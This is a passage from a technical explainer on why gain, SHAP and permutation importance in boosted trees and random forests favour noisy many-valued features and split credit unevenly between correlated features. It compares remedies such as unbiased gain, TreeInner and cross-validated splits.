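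That is the average for a split chosen in advance. Training instead searches for the best split and then judges it on the same rows, which raises the gain further. Take four rows with targets −1, −1, 1 and 1, and assign the values of two noise features at random:

- A yes-or-no feature with two rows on each side has one possible split. It gains 4 with probability ⅓ and 0 otherwise, or 1.33 on average.
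- A continuous feature with four different values has three possible splits. Each of them also gains 1.33 on average, but the best of the three gains 4 with probability ⅓ and 1.33 otherwise, or 2.22 on average.

If a tree can use either feature, the continuous one wins two-thirds of the time and ties in another ninth of cases.

*Just add noise* proves a general version for tables in which no feature is informative. As the number of rows grows, the best gain of a continuous feature grows without limit, though extremely slowly, while the best gain of a feature with a fixed number of categories does not. The probability that the first split uses a continuous feature therefore approaches 1.

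Categorical features have the same advantage if they have enough categories. There are 2ᴷ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide K categories into two groups, so x₂ has 31. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, explain that software can sort the categories by their mean target and test only K − 1 cut points. This saves time but doesn't reduce the bias, because the sorting uses the target and the chosen split is still the best of all the groupings. With equally large categories, the best split on a six-category noise feature gains between 3σ² and 5σ² on average. With 100 categories it gains about 64σ², far more than a continuous noise feature usually gains even with thousands of rows.

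*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a meta-analysis of feature-selection research, cites earlier arguments that this bias is inherent to decision trees.

### How noise scores grow with the number of rounds

In the early rounds, a strong real feature easily provides the best splits. Each split on it leaves less of its effect to fit, until splits on chance patterns in the noise features reduce the training loss more.

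Suppose splitting on one real yes-or-no feature gives a gain of 36, and splitting on any of 20 yes-or-no noise features gives a gain of 1 by chance. The features are uncorrelated, and together their 21 effects account for all the variation in the target. Training uses stumps, a learning rate of 0.5 and no penalties, so each split cuts the gain available from its feature to a quarter of its previous value. The first three rounds split on the real feature, with gains of 36, 9 and 2.25. A fourth split on it would gain only 0.56, so rounds 4 to 23 split on the noise features, once each.

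| Rounds | Total gain of the real feature | Total gain of all noise features | Real feature's share of total gain | Real feature's share of splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.25 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 47.25 | 10 | 83% | 23% |
| 23 | 47.25 | 20 | 70% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 48 | 26.7 | 64% | 5% |

Split count suffers most, because a split that fits noise counts as much as the first split on the real feature.

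Each noise feature in this example still scores far below the real one, but a noise feature can rank first if it can fit many chance patterns. With stumps, long training fits the mean target for every value of a feature, so a noise feature with K values removes (K − 1)σ² of squared error on average. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, with 1,000 rows and almost uncorrelated features, x₁ would remove about 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from its real effect. The six-category x₂ would remove 5, and x₃ would remove 255 if the software groups its values into 256 bins. The learning rate scales all three in the same way, so x₃ would end up with 97% of the total gain. The table would need about 100,000 rows for x₁ to overtake x₃.

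With deeper trees, noise can also enter through small groups of rows. *When Does ℓ₂-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) conjectures that trees in libraries such as XGBoost fit noise by isolating it in small regions. Consistent with this, *Just add noise* shows that if no feature is informative, the best first split cuts off a shrinking fraction of the rows as the table grows.

### What early stopping and penalties can do

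In the example with 20 noise features, the error on validation rows is lowest after round 3, because the next 20 rounds fit patterns that do not appear in new rows. Early stopping ends training only after a set number of rounds without improvement. If that number is ten, training ends after round 13, and the noise features hold 17% of the total gain.

The predictions may not show this. According to XGBoost's *Using the Scikit-Learn Estimator Interface*, the interface's prediction functions automatically use only the trees up to the best round, but the importance scores include the later trees unless the user removes them.

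A model may make many noise splits before it reaches its best round. It often needs hundreds of rounds to learn a complicated real effect, and it can split on a noise feature in any round where that feature's best chance pattern gives a larger gain than what remains of the real effects. When the real feature is as weak as x₁, this can happen in the first round.

The penalty γ sets a minimum gain. At γ = 1.5, XGBoost would reject every noise split in the example and keep the three real ones. But the right value depends on the noise variance and the number of possible splits, and no value can keep x₁ while rejecting noise features with higher gain.

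The penalty λ works differently because it mainly affects small groups of rows. Suppose 1,000 rows have residuals that average zero. A split that isolates one row with a residual of 3 gains 9.0 without a penalty and 4.5 with λ = 1. A split into equal halves with the same unpenalised gain still gains 8.99 with λ = 1. Since the best splits on continuous noise features tend to isolate few rows, λ removes part of these features' advantage. A minimum number of rows per leaf also helps. *Just add noise* shows that the best gain no longer grows without limit if each side of a split has to keep a fixed fraction of the rows.

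### Five noise features in three boosting programs

Adler and Painsky tested how strongly existing software shows the bias. Their tables had 6,000 rows, a yes-or-no target decided by a fair coin, and five uninformative features, one continuous and four categorical with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They trained 100 trees of depth three at a learning rate of 0.1 and repeated the experiment 100 times.

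In LightGBM and a version of Friedman's original method, the features with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the total gain. CatBoost's default score also rose with the number of categories, but less steeply. CatBoost converts categories into numbers with a method designed to keep a row's target from influencing that row's feature value, which limits how well a category can fit noise.

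SHAP importance also rose with the number of categories in both LightGBM and CatBoost, more steeply in LightGBM. SHAP values describe the model's output, and these models did use the noise features. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) reports a similar bias for random forests.

Permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when one column is shuffled. Adler and Painsky computed it on test rows, where it averaged about zero for all five features. It varied more between repetitions for features with many categories, so a single run could still be misleading.

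In a further experiment, the ten-category feature was informative. The target was 1 with probability 0.7 for five of its categories and 0.3 for the other five. The table shows this feature's share of the total importance, which would ideally be 100%.

| Score | Friedman's method | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (CatBoost: default score) | 37% | 42% | 91% |
| SHAP importance | not reported | 55.3% | 90.0% |
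| Permutation importance on test rows | 95.4% | 95.4% | 99.4% |

In LightGBM, switching from gain to SHAP recovered only a small part of the missing importance, but measuring importance on new rows recovered nearly all of it.

### Choosing the feature by cross-validation

Adler and Painsky's own remedy changes how the trees grow. At each point in a tree, their method follows these steps:

1. Divide the rows at that point randomly into five equal parts.
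2. For each feature, find the best split using four of the parts and measure its error on the fifth. Repeat this with each part held out in turn, and average the five errors.
3. Choose the feature with the lowest average error.
4. Find the best split on that feature using all the rows.
5. If even the lowest average error is higher than the error without a split, make a leaf instead.

A feature with 100 categories can still fit noise in four of the parts, but this gives it no advantage in the fifth. The method gave each of the five noise features an importance of zero. In the experiment with one informative feature, that feature received 99.5% of the total gain.

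Real data produced similar differences. A dataset on whether Amazon employees should have access to particular resources has 7,518 resource identifiers in 32,769 rows. Every program except the cross-validated one gave the resource identifier high importance, yet LightGBM and Friedman's method predicted better without it. In a 30,000-row sample of data on online ad clicks, the device address had 25,573 different values, and Friedman's method gave it almost all of the gain.

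The method requires extra searches at every split, and its accuracy was competitive but not always the best. For example, it predicted bicycle rentals somewhat worse than LightGBM, with a typical error of 0.255 against 0.238 on a logarithmic scale. Using it also means retraining the model, so it cannot correct the scores of a finished one.

### Unbiased gain

Zhang and colleagues keep the trees and change the score. Their unbiased gain needs held-out rows, which played no part in training:

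1. For each split, take the gradient sums G, G_L and G_R of the training rows in the undivided group and on the two sides.
2. Send the held-out rows down the tree and count how many reach each side. Let k be the smaller of the two counts.
3. Draw k held-out rows at random from the undivided group, k from the left side and k from the right.
4. In each sample, divide the sum of the gradients by the sum of the Hessians. Call the three ratios q, q_L and q_R.
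5. Compute G_L q_L + G_R q_R − G q.

Ordinary gain without penalties has the same form, except that its ratios come from the training rows. If the feature is useless, the three held-out ratios have the same expected value c, so the result averages (G_L + G_R − G)c. This is zero because the two sides make up the whole group.

For losses such as logistic loss, the equal sample sizes matter because the expected value of the ratio can depend on how many rows it is computed from. With squared error, every Hessian is 1, so the ratio is a plain average and its expected value is the same for any sample size.

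Simply measuring on held-out rows whether a split reduced the error would not give zero. Let a side of a split have n training rows with mean residual a and n held-out rows with mean residual b. Four possible scores treat a noise feature quite differently:

| Contribution of one side | What the score measures | Average for a noise split chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| n a² | Ordinary gain on the training rows | σ² |
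| n b² | Ordinary gain recomputed on the held-out rows | σ² |
| n a b | Unbiased gain | 0 |
| n(2ab − a²) | Fall in held-out error when the leaf values come from training | −σ² |

The last score is negative because the leaf values contain noise from the training rows, which makes predictions for other rows slightly worse.

In the experiment with 0.1·x₁, unbiased gain ranked x₁ first, and Zhang and colleagues report that both noise features scored zero on average. They also tested unbiased gain on 14 real datasets with more than 30 features. They kept the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features by each score, trained a new model on them and compared accuracy on test rows. Unbiased gain had an average rank of 1.43 among four methods, ahead of ordinary gain and permutation importance (both 2.71) and SHAP (3.14).

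Their larger comparison tested a new boosting program, UnbiasedGBM, on 60 classification datasets. UnbiasedGBM divides the training rows into three equal parts. It uses the first to find the best split on each feature, the second to choose which feature to use, and the third to calculate the unbiased gain. If that gain is not positive, the branch stops growing, but the negative value still counts towards the feature's importance. UnbiasedGBM had an average accuracy rank of 1.72, against 2.43 for CatBoost, 2.85 for LightGBM and 3.00 for XGBoost. These ranks suggest that the bias also harms predictions, but they do not test the importance score.

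### TreeInner

Sun arrived at a similar correction from the formula used earlier for the four-row model, which multiplies residuals by changes in prediction. To derive it, give each group of rows in a tree, including groups that the tree later divides, the value it would receive as a leaf:

p = −ηG / (H + λ)

The term G²/(H + λ) in the gain formula is therefore −pG/η. With squared error, −G is the sum of the residuals in the group, so the gain of a split is

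(1/η) × [p_L R_L + p_R R_R − p R]

where R, R_L and R_R are the sums of the residuals in the undivided group and on the two sides. A row that goes left contributes (p_L − p) times its residual, and a row that goes right contributes (p_R − p) times its residual. Let fₘₖ(xᵢ) be the sum of these changes in value for row i over all splits on feature k in tree m. Then

Total gain of k = (1/η) Σ fₘₖ(xᵢ) × (yᵢ − Fₘ₋₁(xᵢ)), summed over all trees m and rows i

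where Fₘ₋₁ is the prediction before tree m. A sum of products like this is called an inner product. Sun compared the formula with XGBoost's own total gain, and after scaling both to sum to 1, the largest differences were mostly around one in a million.

TreeInner applies the same formula to held-out rows. The SHAP version mentioned earlier replaces fₘₖ with SHAP values. Basic TreeInner is almost the same as unbiased gain when the loss is squared error, there is no penalty, and the training and held-out sets have the same number of rows.

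Sun tested the scores on very noisy data. In the regression tasks, the variance of the noise was 100 times that of the signal. One simulated dataset had 50 features with between 2 and 51 values each, and its five informative features all came from the ten with the fewest values. The other dataset combined 80 real genomic measurements with an artificial target. The next table gives the probability that a randomly picked informative feature scores higher than a randomly picked noise feature, averaged over 20 repetitions. Random ranking would give 0.5.

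| Data and task | Total gain | Mean absolute SHAP value | TreeInner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, number | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Simulated, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Genomic, number | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Genomic, yes or no | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On the simulated regression task, total gain was much worse than random because it systematically gave higher scores to noise features with many values. On the genomic data, the bias did less damage and the correction helped less.

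### Should a noise feature score zero on average?

Zhang and colleagues call a score unbiased if it gives a useless feature zero on average, and Adler and Painsky also treat zero as the ideal. Sun disagrees, argues that importance has no well-defined true value, and asks why a useless feature should get "zero instead of negative infinity". In Sun's experiments, TreeInner consistently gave noise features negative scores on held-out rows, and the effect became clearer with more trees.

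Almost the same formula averages zero in one paper and less than zero in the other. The results differ because the proof for unbiased gain requires the held-out gradients to have the same average on both sides of the split, and for a noise feature this is true only until the model has used the feature.

Suppose the first stump splits on a yes-or-no noise feature with a training gain of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The expected held-out score in round 1 is zero. The stump shifts the predictions for all rows towards the chance pattern in the training rows, which leaves half of the pattern in the training residuals and adds half of it, reversed, to the held-out residuals. If the model splits on the feature again, the expected held-out score is ½ × (−½) = −0.25. The next split on the feature has an expected score of ¼ × (−¾) = −0.19. Over many rounds, the sum of the expected held-out scores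 approaches −0.67, while the total training gain approaches 1.33.

For any learning rate η, the held-out sum approaches −(1 − η) times the training total. At η = 0.1, a noise feature would eventually score −90% of its ordinary total gain. The drift is small in a short training run, which may be why Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

Sun also tried a version that first adds up a feature's contributions over all trees, then multiplies the sum by the held-out target instead of the residuals. A noise feature has no connection with the target, however long training runs, so its score should stay close to zero. This version separated informative features from noise less well than TreeInner in three of the four tasks (0.77 against 0.79, 0.92 against 0.96 and 0.80 against 0.87) and practically tied in the fourth.

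Negative scores for noise features don't harm feature selection and may help it. If noise scores spread evenly around zero, about half of the noise features score above zero by chance, but fewer do if the average is negative. However, the size of a negative score depends on how long the model trained, so you can learn little about the data from it. A score that averages zero for noise features is easier to explain to someone who wants to know how much a feature helps.

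### Tests from 2026

As a remedy, *Just add noise* proposes adding a tiny random number to each value of a categorical feature before training, so that every feature has as many distinct values as there are rows. This requires no held-out rows or new software. If the categories are numbered and the shift is at most 0.0001 in either direction, the original categories remain recognisable. On 51 datasets, the noise left the accuracy of XGBoost and random forests essentially unchanged.

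The remedy's effect on the rankings depended on the method. The simulations had 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 yes-or-no features. Five features of each type were informative. In the simplest setting, the probability that an informative feature outscored a noise feature rose from 0.80 to 0.94 for a random forest but fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for XGBoost. One possible reason is that the remedy spreads the credit for noise more evenly without removing it, so yes-or-no noise features can now receive it too.

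The added noise helped XGBoost more when the scores were used in a selection procedure that aims to limit false choices to 10%. The test added a shuffled copy of every column to seven real datasets. On the thyroid disease dataset, the procedure selected an average of 2.7 shuffled columns with ordinary XGBoost scores and 0.3 with the added noise. On the other six datasets, it selected fewer than one on average even without the added noise.

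Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try a correction based on how much a score could change with slightly more data, in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. They add a few imaginary rows of unknown class to the leaves and compute the lowest and highest SHAP values that could result. Adding two such rows to a leaf where two of five rows are positive changes its probability from 40% to between 29% and 57%. The same two rows would barely change the probability in a leaf with 200 positive rows out of 500. Using the cautious end of each range penalises features whose importance comes from small leaves. The experiments cover only single trees and random forests, so they do not show how well this works for boosting.

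### Noise in a single tree

A single tree has the same bias at each split. When trained with the same settings, it makes the same first split as a boosted model, so a noise feature with many values is equally likely to be chosen there in either model.

A small tree gives noise features little importance because it stops splitting early. In the example with 20 noise features, a tree of depth two splits first on the real feature, with a gain of 36, and then on a noise feature in each half, with a gain of 0.5 each time. The real feature gets 97% of the total gain. If the tree keeps growing until it fits every row exactly, that share falls to 36/56, or 64%, the same as after unlimited boosting. A boosted model with few rounds has the same advantage as a small tree.

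Pruning also helps keep noise features out of a single tree. CART first grows a large tree, then removes branches that reduce the error too little for the number of leaves they add, using a threshold chosen by cross-validation. In the example, a threshold of 5 would leave only the split on the real feature, which would then have 100% of the gain.

Stopping at the right size is an alternative to pruning. *EarlyStopping* (2025) describes a Python package that stops growing a regression tree when its mean squared training error has fallen to the noise variance. The paper's simulation has 1,000 training rows and 30 features, of which only four affect the target. The rule did slightly worse on one type of target because it stopped too late, leaving more leaves than the ideal tree has. The simulation also used the true noise variance, which users would normally have to estimate.

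Neither approach can recover a real feature whose effect is as weak as x₁'s. With 1,000 rows, pruning might well remove every split and give all three features a score of zero. The real effect would be missed, but x₂ and x₃ would not rank as the most important columns.

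## Two correlated features: when one tree and the ensemble give different rankings

When two features are correlated, one can mask the other and lower its score to zero, even if the masked feature is strong. *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models* (2020) points out that a feature may never appear in a tree because its splits are slightly worse than another feature's, yet may become prominent once the other feature is removed.

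In the four-row model, the single tree and boosting over many rounds both give x₁ 90% of the importance and x₂ 10%. The two features are uncorrelated, so x₂ gets the same share whether the model splits on it lower in the same tree or in a later round. A stump gives x₂ no importance, but only because it has no second split.

### One tree on two correlated features

Suppose features A and B are each +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half. In 20 rows, both are +1 nine times, both are −1 nine times, and they differ twice, once in each direction. Their correlation is 0.8. The target is A + 0.9B, without noise, so B's effect is almost as large as A's.

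The features and the target all have mean zero, so the covariance of a feature with the target is the average of their product. This covariance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72 for A and 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.70 for B. A stump on A predicts 1.72 on one side and −1.72 on the other, which lowers the squared error by 1.72² = 2.958 per row. A stump on B would lower it by 2.890. (All gains in this section are per row and omit the factor ½.) The stump therefore splits on A, and B gets an importance score of zero.

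A two-level tree then splits both sides on B and fits the target exactly. The target's variance is 3.25, so the splits on B account for the remaining 0.292. A gets 91% of the total gain and B gets 9%, because the split on A has already explained most of the variance that B could have explained.

Noise can also reverse the tree's ranking. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows in the same proportions, and the target includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Which feature has the larger covariance with the target depends only on the 100 rows where A and B differ. In 16% of such samples, the noise would give B the larger covariance, and the tree would give roughly nine-tenths of the credit to B instead of A. Scornet proved that two trees for the same linear model with correlated features can score a feature very differently, and advises against using a single tree's scores even when there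 are no interactions.

### The same features in boosted stumps

For boosted stumps, it is enough to keep track of each feature's covariance with the current residuals. Each round does the following:

1. Split on the feature whose covariance c is larger in absolute value, for a gain of c².
2. Multiply that feature's covariance by 1 − η.
3. Subtract 0.8ηc from the other feature's covariance.

The third step is due to the correlation. The update to the predictions is ηc times the chosen feature, and 0.8 of it lines up with the other one. The first four rounds look very different at a learning rate of 0.1 and at a learning rate of 1:

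| Round | η = 0.1: covariances of A and B | Gain | η = 1: covariances of A and B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.720, 1.700 | A: 2.958 | 1.720, 1.700 | A: 2.958 |
| 2 | 1.548, 1.562 | B: 2.441 | 0, 0.324 | B: 0.105 |
| 3 | 1.423, 1.406 | A: 2.025 | −0.259, 0 | A: 0.067 |
| 4 | 1.281, 1.292 | B: 1.670 | 0, 0.207 | B: 0.043 |

At η = 0.1, the first split reduces A's covariance with the residuals by 0.172 and B's by 0.138, so B now has the larger covariance. Most of the shared information is still in the residuals. At η = 1, the first split removes everything that A can explain, including most of what B could have explained. A's effect in the model is then 1.72 instead of 1. Later splits on A reduce this excess, and their gain is also added to A's total.

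After long training, the shares of total gain are:

| Model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level tree | 91% | 9% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 0.3 | 58% | 42% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 0.1 | 55% | 45% |

Boosting with full steps divides the credit even less evenly than the single tree does, so the more even split comes from the small steps more than from boosting itself. Making the steps smaller still would hardly change the result. With tiny steps, the model splits only on A until A's effect has grown to 0.1 and the two covariances are equal. These splits remove 0.334 of the 3.25. After that, the splits alternate between the two features, and each gets half of the remaining 2.916. A's share is therefore (0.334 + 1.458)/3.25, or 55%.

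All four boosted models end up predicting A + 0.9B. They differ only in the boosting steps that produced this prediction, and total gain depends on those steps. SHAP values depend only on the finished stumps, so the mean absolute values are 1 for A and 0.9 for B at every learning rate.

Research on linear regression has found the same contrast. *Least Angle Regression* notes that forward selection, which takes full steps, may eliminate useful predictors because they are correlated with the first one chosen, and that a version with thousands of tiny steps is more cautious. *Characterizing L2Boosting* (2012) shows that with very small steps, boosted linear regression can cycle between the same features for long periods, as the boosted trees do here with A and B. The paper also identifies a condition under which correlation keeps desirable features out of the model.

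### A third feature, and deeper trees

A has ranked first in every case so far. The order changes if we add a feature C, which is also +1 or −1 but independent of A and B, and let the target be A + 0.9B + C. C adds 1 to the target's variance, bringing it to 4.25.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level tree | 70% | 7% | 24% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 1 | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Boosted stumps, η = 0.1 | 42% | 34% | 24% |

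The tree ranks C second and B third, while boosting with small steps reverses that order. A two-level tree would split on A and then on C, so B would not appear.

A small learning rate does not always help. When A and B are the only features in the table, boosted trees of depth two repeat the same splits in every round, as the fever and cough trees did, so B's share stays at 9% at any learning rate.

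With C in the table, trees of depth two are too small to fit every feature at once. At η = 0.1, the second-level splits use C for dozens of rounds, and the top split alternates between A and B as it does with stumps. A small learning rate therefore divides the importance between correlated features when each tree is too small to fit all the features, which is usually the case in a table with many of them.

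### How a random forest spreads the credit

A random forest reaches a similar result without small steps. *Random Forests*, another chapter of the textbook by Hastie and colleagues, explains that the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split. When the subset for the top split leaves out A, the tree can split on B instead.

If each split of a fully grown tree considers one random feature, half of the trees use A before B. A gains 2.958 when it is used first and 0.360 when it is used second, while B gains 2.890 when first and 0.292 when second. On average, A gets 51% of their combined gain and B gets 49%. If every split could consider both features, nearly all trees on a large table would start with A, and averaging them would leave the shares close to 91% and 9%. The nearly equal shares therefore come more from limiting each split to one feature than from averaging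 the trees.

Hiding features in a boosted model with η = 1 would not balance the scores of A and B as it does in a forest. The stump in round 1 would use A or B at random, and whichever it used would end up with 95% or 93% of the gain. Each forest tree fits the original target, so the random choices even out across trees, but the later trees in a boosted model fit only what the first tree left unexplained.

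In the textbook chapter's comparison on spam email data, boosting left some features unused, while the random forest used them all. The forest's wider spread of importance is not necessarily more accurate. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) simulated features with unequal correlations and averaged gain-based scores over 1,000 runs. The noise features scored highest, above the features that determined the target. A feature correlated with several useful ones can receive credit from all of them, as "any" did in the customers' bills example.

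### Testing the textbook and the tutorial

*Boosting and Additive Trees* attributes the reduction in masking to shrinkage. The results for the boosted stumps are consistent with this, as B's share rises from 5% to 45% when η falls from 1 to 0.1. However, shrinkage has no effect on the depth-two trees on A and B.

Friedman instead pointed to the much larger number of splits in a boosted model. In this example, more splits alone do not help. At η = 1, the splits alternate between A and B indefinitely, but B gets only 5% of the gain.

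XGBoost's tutorial *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* claims nearly the opposite of the textbook. It says that when two features are perfectly correlated, a random forest divides the importance about equally between them, whereas boosting gives all of it to one or the other. It says this happens because boosting tends not to return to a relationship it has already learned, but adds that reality is not always that simple.

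That explanation fits η = 1, the value the tutorial uses for its model. With a smaller learning rate, boosting keeps fitting the same relationship over many rounds. The tutorial's claim then still holds for identical columns if the software always breaks ties by taking the first column. If it broke ties at random with η = 0.1, each column would typically get between a third and two-thirds of the importance.

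The tutorial's data are not enough to settle this question. They cover 84 arthritis patients, with age in years and several yes-or-no columns derived from it. Age gets 62% of the gain, and the three highest-scoring derived columns get 4% together. But the comparison favors age, because the derived columns are coarser and age can be split at many thresholds.

The tutorial also describes the concentration of importance on one feature as useful. If ten correlated features split the importance in a forest, each may look unimportant, and a reader may miss that the information they carry is essential. With boosting, one of them stands out, and the reader can look for features correlated with it.

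### Experiments with correlated groups in XGBoost

The two-feature example has no noise and only yes-or-no features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, ran a larger test with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The five features in each group had the same effect on the target. They measured how unevenly SHAP importance was divided within groups by dividing the standard deviation by the mean.

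For one XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees, this unevenness rose from 0.170 without correlation to 0.258 at a correlation of 0.9. When the SHAP values were averaged over 30 models trained with different random seeds, it rose only from 0.169 to 0.180. Averaging also made the rankings more reproducible. On a breast cancer dataset with many near-duplicate measurements, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.376 for the usual method of keeping the best tuned model and 0.925 for averages over a deliberately varied set of models.

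Caraker and colleagues attribute the unevenness to a lasting advantage for whichever feature the model uses first. In the recursion for A and B, however, a split on A lowers A's covariance by ηc and B's by only 0.8ηc, which puts A at a disadvantage in the next round. The very large model also had a higher test error than the retrained models (0.733 against 0.576), and its rankings were the least reproducible even without correlation. Some of its unevenness may therefore come from fitting noise. Averaging independent models helps regardless of which explanation is right.

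Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, counted splits in XGBoost models with a learning rate of 1 and two groups of five correlated features. The table shows how many times as many splits the first-used feature had as the others in its group:

| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
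| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.62 |

The paper's idealised theory predicts a ratio of about 10 at a correlation of 0.95, far above any of these ratios. The ratios may still understate how concentrated the gain was, because at η = 1, A and B had equal split counts even though the ratio of their gains was 95 to 5. Every model used the same learning rate, so the table cannot show its effect.

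The paper's main theorem is that if two equally good models rank A and B in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can agree with both. The remaining options are a ranking that changes between training runs, a ranking that contradicts some of the models, or a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties within correlated groups.

### Why neither ranking is simply right

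Whether B is important depends on what one would do with the answer. For the two-feature target A + 0.9B, four reasonable measures give very different values:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error removed when it is the only feature | 2.96 | 2.89 |
| Squared error added by retraining without it | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Squared error added by shuffling its column in the finished model | 2.00 | 1.62 |
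| Change in the target when it alone goes from −1 to +1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Suppose A and B are two pollutants from traffic and the target is a measure of asthma. A city that wants to predict asthma can save money by measuring only A. A model retrained on A alone would give A an effect of 1.72, because A would also stand in for B, and the model would still explain 91% of the variance. The tree's low score for B is therefore a good guide to this decision.

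A city that wants to reduce asthma needs to know the effect of removing one pollutant and leaving the other. If the formula describes causes, removing B helps almost as much as removing A, so the nearly equal shares from boosting with small steps are the better guide. But the shares are nearly equal only because the covariances happen to be close, and no importance score can establish that either pollutant causes asthma.

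Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of accuracy counts equal sharing of importance within a correlated group as correct, although a model that uses only one of two correlated features can have a legitimate explanation in which only that feature matters. *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models* presents a method for building such models. The method requires a new feature to reduce the error by more than a feature already in use would, so that only one or a few features from a correlated set remain.

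Retraining without one feature at a time is also misleading here, because A and B each look dispensable even though removing both would lose everything. *FastBDT* (2016), which describes a boosting program, suggests retraining without each feature, permanently removing the most important one, and then repeating the process. Once A is gone, B's score rises from 0.29 to 2.89. The full procedure takes N(N + 1)/2 training runs for N features, or 1,275 for 50 features.

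### Scoring correlated features as a group

Much of the difference between the rankings disappears if correlated features share one score. In the example with C, A and B together account for 76% of the total gain in the three-level tree, in the boosted stumps at both learning rates and in a forest that considers one random feature per split. These methods divide that 76% differently between A and B, but they all rank the pair first and C second when the pair has one score.

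The group's total gain is the sum of its members' total gains, but average gains cannot be added. SHAP values can be added if this is done for each row before taking absolute values. For A and B, this gives a mean of 1.72. Adding their separate means gives 1.9, which is too high because the two effects partly cancel in the rows where A and B differ.

A group score also includes variance that belongs to no single member. If A and B were independent, they would contribute 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 to the variance of the target. The correlation adds 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, for a total of 3.25. Scornet also finds that this added variance gives a positively correlated pair a larger importance as a group.

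The extra term can also be negative. If the target were A − 0.9B + C, the effects of A and B would be as large as before, but the pair would contribute only 1.81 − 1.44 = 0.37 and would rank below C. The group score measures how much of the variation in this table comes from the pair, so it could change considerably in a table where A and B are less correlated.

Grouping also requires deciding which features belong together. A correlation threshold may put A in the same group as a feature barely correlated with it, because both are correlated with B. Large groups also collect more gain from noise because they offer more candidate splits. It is safest to define the groups before training, using the correlations or knowledge of what the columns measure, and to publish the individual scores alongside the group totals.

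## One tree against the ensemble on real data: how far the rankings agree

The examples so far had few informative features and mostly invented data. A real dataset can have dozens of useful features, and a single tree and an ensemble will rarely rank them all identically. How far the two rankings agree can depend on the measure of agreement used.

### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, depends on how far each feature moves between two rankings. If d is the difference between a feature's two positions, and there are n features without ties, then

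ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1.

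Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each list. Studies often report it as the Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. With k = 5, four shared features give 4/6 = 0.67, three give 0.43 and one gives 0.11.

In the example with the correlated features A and B and the independent feature C, the three-level tree ranked them A, C, B, and boosting with small steps ranked them A, B, C. B and C each move by one position, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.5. Only that pair of the three changes order, so τ = 0.33. Both rankings put A first, but their top-two lists share only A of the three features.

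A single tree's ranking has many ties because every feature the tree leaves out scores zero. Tied features usually each get the average of the positions they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions.

### The spam e-mails

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* fits both kinds of model to a set of 4,601 e-mails, holding back 1,536 for testing. The task is to tell spam from genuine e-mail using 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters.

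*Boosting and Additive Trees* reports a test error of 4.5% for boosting and 8.7% for a pruned tree. Hastie (2020), in *Trees Bagging Random Forests and Boosting*, also gives 8.7%, next to a drawing of a tree with 17 leaves. The textbook prints a tree with the same splits, but the errors at its leaves add up to 143 of the 1,536 test e-mails, or 9.3%. By either figure, the tree makes about twice as many errors as the boosted model.

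The textbook ranks all 57 features for the boosted model but gives no importance scores for the tree. However, its drawing shows how many test e-mails reach each point and how many of them the tree would misclassify there. This is enough to work out how much each split lowers the squared error on the test e-mails, and so to score the 13 features that the tree uses:

| Feature | Share of the tree's total | Position in the tree | Position in the boosted model |
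|---|---|---|---|
| $ | 42.7% | 1 | 2 |
| remove | 22.6% | 2 | 4 |
| ! | 10.6% | 3 | 1 |
| hp | 8.7% | 4 | 3 |
| Average run of capital letters | 5.6% | 5 | 6 |
| free | 2.4% | 6 | 5 |
| Longest run of capital letters | 2.1% | 7 | 8 |
| george | 2.0% | 8 | 9 |
| edu | 1.6% | 9 | 11 |
| our | 1.3% | 10 | 13 |
| 1999 | 0.3% | 11 | 16 |
| receive | 0.1% | 12 | 20 |
| business | 0.1% | 13 | 17 |

The two rankings are remarkably similar, considering how differently the models predict. The same six features lead both lists. Among the 13 features that the tree uses, ρ is 0.96 and τ is 0.87. (The scores for the last three features rest on splits that separate only one to five e-mails from the rest, so their order means little.)

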